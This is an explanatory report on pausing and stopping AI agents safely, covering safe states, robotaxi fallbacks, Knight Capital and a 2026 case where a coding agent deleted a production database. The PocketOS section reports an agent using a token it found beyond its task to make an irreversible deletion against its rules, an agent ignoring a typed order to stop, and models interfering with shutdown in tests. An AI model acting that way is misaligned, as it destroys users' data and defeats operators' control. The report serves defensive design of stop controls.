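# Pausing AI Systems Safely: Halting Outputs, Queuing Inputs, Preserving Evidence and Resuming

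## What it means to pause an AI system safely

Pausing an AI system means stopping it and keeping its state, with the intention of starting it again. A shutdown ends the run, whether or not anyone keeps the state. The difference is small for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It matters much more for an agent, which is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can send messages, change files and spend money. An operator might stop an agent because it is misbehaving, because an attacker has got into it, or because a service it relies on has failed. The operator then has to decide what condition to leave the agent in, what to do with requests that keep arriving, what to save for investigators, and when the agent may run again.

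Designers of agent software already treat a pause and a final stop as different commands. In *enclawed* (2026), a framework that adds security controls to a personal AI assistant, an operator can switch a session between running and paused but has no command to resume a stopped session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a pause using the agent's current execution state σ, a condition φ and an optional time limit τ. The software suspends the agent, then resumes it from σ once φ becomes true or τ runs out. A time limit makes sense for routine pauses, such as holding back a risky tool call while a second check finishes. It would be a bad idea after an incident, when the agent would restart merely because time had passed. An incident calls for a restart condition, which is something that someone must show or change before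 the agent may run again.

Operators also have milder and harsher options than a pause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers provide a range of interventions, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination, and build them outside the agent's reasoning loop.

### Safe states

Engineers of boilers, brakes and railway signals had to decide how to leave a machine after a fault long before anyone built AI agents. They call the condition they aim for a safe state. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics. Its volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC means equipment under control and safety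 means freedom from unacceptable risk.

The equipment under control is the boiler or the train, and the standard treats the system that controls it as something separate. Switching off the controller is therefore no guarantee of a safe state, since what counts is the condition of the boiler. For an AI agent the counterpart of the boiler is whatever the agent acts on, say a bank account or a customer database. The agent can be completely still while the account is in a mess. IEC 61508 also counts damage to property and the environment as harm, whereas its offshoot for road vehicles, ISO 26262, counts only injury to people. For agents that handle money and data, the wider definition is the useful one. (A draft of the next edition, which IEC circulated in 2025 under the same title, adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. The 61508 Association's *Standards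 Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication.)

A note to the IEC definition adds that some safe states exist only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. A hovering drone, for example, is safe while its controller runs but falls when the controller stops. According to the oil and gas industry's version of the definition, reproduced on IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* page, a state that is safe for one function may make a hazardous event more likely for another. Pausing an agent that sends medication reminders prevents wrong reminders but also stops the correct ones.

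ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found the automotive definitions inconsistent and proposed a more general one: "State in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk." They add that nobody can judge this from the system alone. When an automated car pulls over after a fault, other road users have to adapt to it, and a car that halts in the wrong place, as some robotaxis in San Francisco did, is not in a safe state. A workable definition of a safe state for an AI system is therefore a condition that people can put the system into, and leave it in, without unacceptable risk given its surroundings.

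Reaching a safe state also takes time. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, calls the interval between a fault and the safe state "emergency operation" and limits it to the longest time the vehicle can keep going in that mode without unreasonable risk. An agent that needs to finish or undo something before it stops also goes through such an interval, but its designers rarely have a figure for how long it can last without unreasonable risk.

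### Systems that can stop and systems that can't

Stolte and colleagues classify systems by what they still do after a fault. A fail-operational system continues its function at full performance. A fail-degraded system continues at reduced performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode, which lets the driver keep going at a lower speed. A fail-safe system stops its function and moves to a well-defined safe condition. A system that cannot maintain a safe state is fail-unsafe.

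Their worked example is a car with fully electronic steering, in which two motors, A and B, push the steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops applying force. Taken by itself, motor A is fail-safe, but the safety of the steering depends on motor B. If B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B is too weak even for that, the car is fail-unsafe, even though motor A stopped in the same way. The labels also hold only for a particular combination of faults. A system that can handle one failure may not be able to handle two, so calling a whole system "fail-safe" without specifying the faults is imprecise.

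Aircraft are the usual example of a system that must keep working. A plane in the air cannot switch off its flight computers and wait, so avionics designers aim for what Hitt and Mulcare (2001) describe as "continuous, safe operation in the presence of faults".

Some AI systems can simply be stopped, while others need something to take over. A writing assistant that stops responding annoys its users but probably does little else. If an agent runs the cooling of a data centre, its operator needs a substitute or a reduced mode ready before stopping it. Many office agents could have a reduced mode in which they can still read and draft but can't send, delete or pay. Even where stopping is acceptable, silence has effects. Stolte and colleagues point out that when a system is supposed to be active all the time, a sudden lack of output is itself information. Programs that get no answer from an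 agent may repeat their requests or turn to another agent.

Some of the textbooks that Stolte and colleagues review also include the restart condition in older language, requiring a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as an external reset.

### What an agent's state consists of

An agent has much more state to preserve than a limp motor, and that state is stored in several places. For example, a company might use an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice from a mailbox, compares it with the purchase order, asks a manager for approval, sends the payment to the bank, waits for the confirmation and writes the transaction number into the company's ledger. At any moment its state includes the following.

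- The model's weights, meaning the numbers that training produced, and the configuration around them: instructions, settings, the list of tools. These seldom change during a run. Keeping them is mostly a matter of noting the exact version, although a company that rents its model from a provider does not hold the weights itself.
- The conversation so far and any longer-term memory. This is where the agent has the invoice, the comparison with the purchase order and the manager's answer.
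- Files and running processes. A half-written spreadsheet on a disk can survive when someone kills the program. Whatever the program held only in working memory does not.
- Credentials, such as the token that lets the agent into the bank's payment service. Anyone who restores a saved copy of a live token restores the power to pay with it.
- Pending actions: tool calls that wait for an approval, retries that wait for a timer, tasks that the agent has handed to helper agents. Some are in-flight actions, which the agent has already sent and which nobody has yet confirmed as done or failed.
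- The outside world, which here means the bank's books, the supplier's books and the emails in other people's inboxes.

An operator can copy most of this list, but not the last item. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a set of parts that each change at their own pace, and a checkpoint as a saved copy of chosen parts. The model also includes an outside world that stays as it is when someone restores the agent to an earlier point. Even a checkpoint of every internal part would leave out the payment systems and mailboxes, so a restored agent resumes with outdated information about the world. A change that the agent has made in the outside world, such as a payment or a sent message, is an external effect, and restoring the agent does not undo it.

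This is also why it isn't enough to ask whether the agent has stopped. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines the phrase "safe state" in the EU's AI Act, gives a non-exhaustive list of six places where someone can intervene in a running agent. By this account, whether the agent has reached a safe state depends on at which of them the operator intervened and what the operator preserved at each step.

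### Four jobs that get in each other's way

A pause has to halt the agent's outputs, hold the inputs that keep arriving, preserve the state, and make a restart possible.

Halting outputs is hard because an agent may be doing several things at once. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the pause and cancel commands of several agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. While a run was paused for human approval, its parallel branches could keep acting, and the researchers found no framework documentation that mentions this. Cancelling a run could leave tools working in the background. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software that connects a model to its tools, describes the design choice behind such gaps. Checking for a stop once per step requires few checks, but a tool can start between them. Checking before every tool start and every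 new request prevents this but requires more checks.

Incoming requests need an input queue, a durable store that keeps them until the agent can take them. The requests waiting at restart are the backlog. State should be preserved both for whoever restarts the agent, who wants a recent, consistent state, and for investigators, who want everything exactly as it was, including the parts that went wrong. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running many agents, requires that termination leave behind the final state and evidence "rather than simply deleting the process".

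An operator usually can't halt outputs, queue inputs, preserve evidence and resume equally well at the same time. The fastest way to halt outputs is to kill the agent's processes, but *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that this loses partial work. Killing a program in the middle of a change can also leave shared data half altered. To avoid this, the *enclawed* agent checks for a stop or pause command only between actions, when its data are in order. The current action therefore runs to its end even after the operator gives the command. An agent that deletes one customer record a second and needs thirty seconds to reach such a point will delete thirty more records before it stops.

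Cleaning up after an agent can destroy evidence. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects on it when necessary, and customers whose files have vanished will want them back at once. But restoring the files can overwrite the disk as the agent left it, and ending a stray process erases its memory. The operator can copy everything first, but meanwhile the customers go without their files and the stray process keeps running unless someone has frozen it.

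The backlog of requests grows while the agent's behavior is investigated, and some requests go stale. The people waiting for answers will press for the agent's return, perhaps before anyone understands why it misbehaved. No single order of priorities seems to fit every case. If the agent is doing damage quickly, stopping it is worth losing its memory, but if the damage is already done, the memory may be the most valuable thing left.

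### An invoice, half paid

An operator might stop the invoice-paying agent, for an unrelated reason, just after it has instructed the bank to pay a supplier's €4,800 invoice, which the manager had approved. The agent has not yet received the bank's confirmation or updated the ledger, so the invoice is still marked as open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that, after a stop, the software accurately report to the model what happened to each interrupted tool call, with different wording for calls that did not run and calls that did not finish. Here the software cannot determine what happened, because only the bank can confirm whether the instruction was lost on the way or the supplier has already been paid.

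Stopping the agent's process does not cancel the payment it has already sent. Halting outputs could therefore mean asking the bank to cancel the payment, or only preventing the agent from sending anything more. The operator could have waited a few seconds for the confirmation and the ledger entry before stopping the agent, but that would have let an agent under suspicion keep writing to the company's ledger.

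Meanwhile, new invoices arrive. One incoming email may be a reminder from the same supplier, sent before the payment arrived. Something has to hold these messages, and someone has to work out whether the reminder is a new request or a repeat of the old one.

Evidence that the payment went out may exist only in a process's working memory and in the bank's records. What does the operator have to copy, and how soon, so that an investigator can later tell whether the payment was never sent or was sent without a record?

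When the agent restarts, its last saved state shows the invoice as approved and unpaid, and its next step is to pay it. Wu and colleagues started from a similar state and got an agent to pay twice under a single approval. Who has to ask the bank whether the invoice has already been paid before the agent takes that step, and does the manager's approval still count if the bank is slow to answer?

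## Stopping a vehicle: robotaxis in San Francisco, 2023 and 2025

A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human driver. When its software can't continue a trip, it has to stop the car somewhere, and some places on a city street are much worse than others. In San Francisco this has gone wrong in two opposite ways. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then moved when it should have stayed where it was. In December 2025 cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, remained stopped at junctions when they should have driven on.

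### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the resting state a minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineers' association SAE International. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that J3016 requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope. A car can therefore be in a minimal risk condition without being safe.

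Regulation No. 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, governs how a car reaches that condition. It covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, or if there is a serious failure, the system performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre". Once the manoeuvre has brought the car to a standstill, the car may not move off again without manual input. A robotaxi has no driver to give that input, so its designers have to decide what else may set it moving.

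They also have to decide how the vehicle chooses between driving on, pulling over and stopping in its lane. Cruise's approach is public because of the 2023 collision. In January 2024, Cruise filed two investigation reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical cause (Cruise, 2024). Exponent's report includes Cruise's ranking of faults.

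| Degraded state | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system, steering clear of junctions and other high-risk places |
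| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The options are ordered by how well the car must still be able to drive. Returning to the depot takes nearly all of its abilities, but stopping in the lane takes so few that the car can still do it when the other options are no longer possible, even though this leaves it in the worst place.

This ranking deals with faults in the car itself. After a crash, Cruise's software used a separate procedure, which estimated the collision's severity from factors such as the type of object and which side of the car was hit. A severe collision led to an emergency stop, and a less severe one to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulled over, away from active traffic.

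### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the next lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car's software began sending braking commands 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, because the car could still have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane.

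The car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, with her legs protruding from beneath it.

Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The software carried out its crash procedure, which used the woman's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. The car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that the procedure relied on, and only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so it selected a pullover instead of an emergency stop.

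The car was already in the outermost lane, so pulling over should have required no movement. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. If it had got either fact right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The software no longer recognized the object as a person, but this made no difference because Cruise's procedure treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as cautiously as a pedestrian. There was no similar safeguard against a mistake about the object's location, and that mistake turned out to matter just as much.

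A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. At 3.8 seconds, her body's resistance set off the traction control. At 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the car entered a degraded state and began to stop. A check for faults in the car therefore ended the dragging, while the software was still not tracking the woman. Without that check, Koopman notes, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

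Cruise also had remote assistance staff who could have checked the scene. They connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them. He suggests that it didn't because the public had sharply criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic, which gave the company a reason to get cars out of the way quickly. The emergency services arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car exactly where it was while they freed the pedestrian.

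Within three minutes, the car sent a 14-second clip that covered only the first stop, showing the collision but not the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data finished uploading. By then the company had spent the night correcting press reports about who had hit the woman first. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise staff tried to play the full video, in several cases over poor internet connections, and did not mention the dragging themselves.

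Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running, which Koopman considers a separate mistake. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and in November the company recalled 950 cars. The chief executive resigned. Cruise also dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

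### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Two years later a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases the software first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car stays stopped until a reply comes.

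This is close to what Koopman wanted from Cruise. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Answering a request from one car at a broken light takes a person a few moments. But on 20 December, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, all facing the same problem.

In its answers to the utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests to its assistants rose well above normal and came in faster than they could handle, so replies took longer and some cars stood at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. It directed cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day wherever the power was back.

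Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours, nearly two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. This would fit with cars that were able to drive and were only waiting for confirmation, but Waymo says the total also includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers. The company has not published how many stops were waits for confirmation or how long those waits lasted.

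*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. First responders recorded at least four cases in which they moved cars themselves, but Waymo knew of only two. SFMTA concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it also thinks its staff reported too few incidents because they had more urgent work.

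Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Cancelling rides stops new trips but doesn't remove cars already in the road. Removing them was hard because the hotline for first responders was overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told a later city hearing that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed the hotline.

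Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's remedies fit that reading. An alert now warns staff of a sudden increase in requests about dead traffic lights so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors at the hearing in March 2026 doubted that the promised changes were enough. The alert and the blackout marking are both specific to dead traffic lights, and the next large stoppage had a different cause.

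### More fleets stop in 2026

When crowds came to watch fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of charge. A car that waits with its computers running drains its battery, and once the battery is flat, the car can no longer pull over.

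The largest stoppage of the year was in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Firstpost. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy, and they stopped where they were, some on ring roads. The column also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

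That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes, although its cars had been operating again in some outer districts since August. If the explanation is right, every car followed a rule that would have been defensible for a single car with a broken radio. A draft Chinese national standard, finished in June, would require a car to use its on-board systems to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance.

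A fleet can also stop only part of its service. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered work zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The ban covered the roads where the problem had appeared and didn't require Waymo to park its whole fleet.

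### Rules for other AI systems

Designers of other AI systems could borrow Cruise's ranking of faults fairly directly, by preparing more than one safe state and noting what has to be working for each. If the bank's payment service is down, the agent that pays invoices can keep reading them and preparing payments. If a manager doubts the agent's judgement, it can hold every payment for approval. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, the operator should revoke its access to the bank at once, even in the middle of a payment, and have a person correct the accounts. Like stopping a car in its lane, this leaves problems to clear up, but it works without the agent's cooperation.

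The choice between such states depends on a belief about the situation, and designers should ask what happens if that belief is wrong. For the Cruise car, let p be the probability that a person is under the car, H the harm of dragging that person, and B the harm of blocking the lane for a minute while someone checks. Moving at once makes sense only if p × H is smaller than B. If dragging a person is a million times worse than blocking a lane for a minute, p must be below one in a million, and no car that has just hit an unidentified object can be that sure nobody is there.

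The check should also use evidence from a source other than the one that led to the system's conclusion. Cruise's software inferred a side impact from its tracking data. More of that data would probably not have corrected the error, but the left camera or a remote assistant might have. For the invoice agent, the other source is the bank's records.

Waymo's cars referred uncertain cases to people for such checks, but the people couldn't keep up. Human checks therefore require enough staff for the day when every unit needs one, or a rule for what to do when nobody replies in time. For example, Waymo could have had its cars turn off the road before the junction and park.

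Limiting how many cars fall back at once would help, but it is hard because a car that has to stop cannot be ordered to keep driving just because many others have already stopped. The limit has to take effect earlier, while the cars can still move. A company can cap the number of cars that depend on one team of assistants, stop accepting new trips as soon as the assistants' replies slow down, and withdraw cars in batches while the roads are still clear. Waymo withdrew its cars in waves, but it did not suspend rides until almost an hour after the surge began. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet.

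Stopped cars can also block each other, a risk that adding up the risks of single cars would miss. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. He doubts that a company can do this easily if it treats each car as independent. Similarly, if a business runs 500 copies of an agent that all use the same model and payment service, one outage can send all 500 to the same few managers for approval.

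### Where agents differ from cars

The biggest difference is whether the system can be trusted to choose how it stops. Cruise's software made an error, but nobody suspected it of hiding anything, and it is reasonable for a car to select its own fallback when a decision has to come within a second. An operator may be stopping an agent because its judgement or its reports have become unreliable. In that case, software outside the agent has to decide whether the agent should finish its work, hand it over or freeze, probably with less knowledge of what the agent was doing.

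Agents do have some advantages over cars. A moving car needs time and distance to stop, while software can often hold an agent between two actions for as long as necessary. An operator can also copy an agent's internal state and restore it later, but cannot return a car to its state before a collision.

On the other hand, a stopped car is easy to find. Passers-by in San Francisco could see the stranded Waymos and phone the city, and firefighters could move some of them by hand. A stalled agent may go unnoticed until a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. It is also harder to tell whether an agent has stopped. A car has stopped when its speed is zero, but a stopped agent can still have helper agents running and payments in progress.

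## Halting outputs: Knight Capital in 2012 and a deleted database in 2026

Software can stop at once, but in practice people are slow to stop it because they notice the problem late, argue about what it is, or have no switch that covers everything the software is doing. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a program that was sending unwanted orders, and lost more than $460 million. A quicker stop would have helped Knight a great deal. It would not have helped the small company whose database an AI coding agent deleted in about nine seconds in April 2026.

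### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the accident in detail. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

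The trouble began with Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 its technicians set out to replace Power Peg with new code on eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. One technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.

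When customers' orders arrived with the flag on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Its trading also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight made more than half of all trades.

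From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

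Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Rolling back is a normal response to trouble after an update, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

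Knight needed a correct diagnosis to repair SMARS, but not to disconnect it. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could send wrong orders. Waymo's remedies after the power cut were similarly narrow, dealing with dead traffic lights. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the exchanges.

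### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match, searched for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume, which held the production database with the live data of PocketOS's customers. Railway's server carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

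PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, including the power to delete volumes. Crane complains that Railway gave no warning of this and offered no way to restrict a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab points out that customers could create tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Those tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane also wants to limit which actions it can take, so that a token for managing domains can't delete anything.

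When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case the deletion was a mistake. Deletions sent directly to its programming interface (API), as the agent's was, took effect at once. Eleven days before the agent's deletion, a human customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API and asked for help on Railway's support forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, so Railway's staff already knew how the command behaved when the agent used it.

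At first the PocketOS data looked lost too. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups with the volume, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume would delete them. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as their customers arrived to pick up cars.

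Railway, however, also keeps off-site disaster backups. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Both he and Railway's chief executive said this took 30 minutes from when the two got in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report that mistakenly calls Cursor a Railway product. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". The lasting damage was therefore about two days of disruption. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API commands and to the deletion of backups.

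### Why the switch has to be outside the model

Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited actions like this. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. But it does show that the model had access to the rule and that the rule did not prevent the deletion. Crane described system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

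The same goes for an instruction to stop. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands, which a Cursor employee blamed on a bug. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (Fortune, 2025). Models have also interfered with the shutdown mechanism in some tests.

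This is why the Singapore Consensus calls for such controls to be outside the agent's reasoning loop. The agent also must not be able to change the switch. This is hard to ensure. The PocketOS agent came across a powerful token in an unrelated file, and an agent may come across the switch's password in the same way if it is stored in a file on the same machine.

### Where to cut

An operator can interrupt an agent's outputs at several points between the model and the outside world. The speeds below are typical but depend on the design.

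| Where | How fast | What still gets through | What happens to in-flight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token stream: the text that the model is generating | A fraction of a second | Tool calls already issued, background tools, helper agents | They continue |
| Tool gateway: software that forwards the agent's tool calls | At the next call | Anything that doesn't use the gateway, such as a script the agent started earlier | They finish, and the gateway can record the results |
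| Credentials: the tokens that other services accept | Seconds if the service checks each token centrally, otherwise until the token expires, often up to an hour | Requests already accepted, and any credentials the operator doesn't know about | Single requests usually finish, but a task that needs several can break off halfway |
| Network | At once for new connections; open ones need a separate command | Changes to local files, and requests that have already left | The other service may complete them, but its reply gets lost |
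| Process: the running program itself | About a second on one machine, longer across many | Jobs on other machines, and programs that the agent started separately | They may still complete, and the program's memory of them is gone |

Cutting the token stream is enough to halt a chatbot, because text is its only output. With an agent, the cut happens upstream of the tools, so any that the model has already called keep running.

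The tool gateway is usually the best place to start, because it can block new actions while still collecting the results of earlier ones. Its weakness is that a single tool can perform many different actions. Coding agents normally have a tool for running commands, and the PocketOS agent used such a command to delete the database. A gateway that checked only the tool's name would have logged the deletion as a routine command and let it through. To prevent the deletion, the gateway would have had to inspect the command itself, or the operator would have had to block direct access to Railway.

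Revoking credentials works even if the agent bypasses the gateway, but only for credentials the operator has listed. PocketOS could have revoked every token it had deliberately given the agent, and the agent would still have had the one it found. Information Age quotes Crane's answer to people who accused the company of giving the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it." For a stop to work, the list has to include every credential the agent can reach, whether or not the operator provided it.

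The obvious way to halt Knight's output was to cut the connection between SMARS and the exchanges. That would have stopped new orders, but an order already at an exchange can still lead to a trade, so the broker also has to ask the exchange to cancel it. The SEC criticised Knight's position limits for leaving out such outstanding orders. Suppose a firm has a $2 million limit, $1.9 million in completed trades and another $500,000 in outstanding orders. The firm is within its limit if only completed trades count, but it can reach $2.4 million without sending another order. An agent's limits should likewise count every action in progress as if it had succeeded.

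These cuts work well together. An operator who suspects an agent might first close the gateway and collect replies for a few seconds, then revoke the credentials, block the network and freeze the process instead of killing it.

### Hard and graceful stops

A hard stop cuts the agent off immediately, even mid-task. A graceful stop lets it reach a clean stopping point first, as *enclawed* does. Someone has to decide whether unfinished work or further actions would be worse. Ten more seconds may save a day of repairs if the agent is halfway through moving records between two databases, but may be much worse than any half-finished task if it is sending customers' details to a stranger.

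A graceful stop also depends on the system detecting when its work is done, and at Knight this detection had failed. Without its counter, Power Peg never registered an order as finished, so an instruction to finish the current orders and then stop would have had no effect. Any graceful stop should therefore have a time limit, after which a hard stop follows automatically.

If the operator no longer trusts the agent, a compromise is to let other software clean up. The gateway refuses all new calls from the agent but waits for and records the replies to calls already sent. For the invoice agent, the bank's confirmation would reach the company's records, but the agent could not act on it.

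### How many actions get through

The number of actions an agent takes between going wrong and coming to a halt follows from a simple sum:

actions taken = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time) + in-flight actions

Detection time runs from the first bad action to the alarm. Decision time is how long people take to order a stop, and propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every part of the system. In-flight actions also count because they may still complete after the stop.

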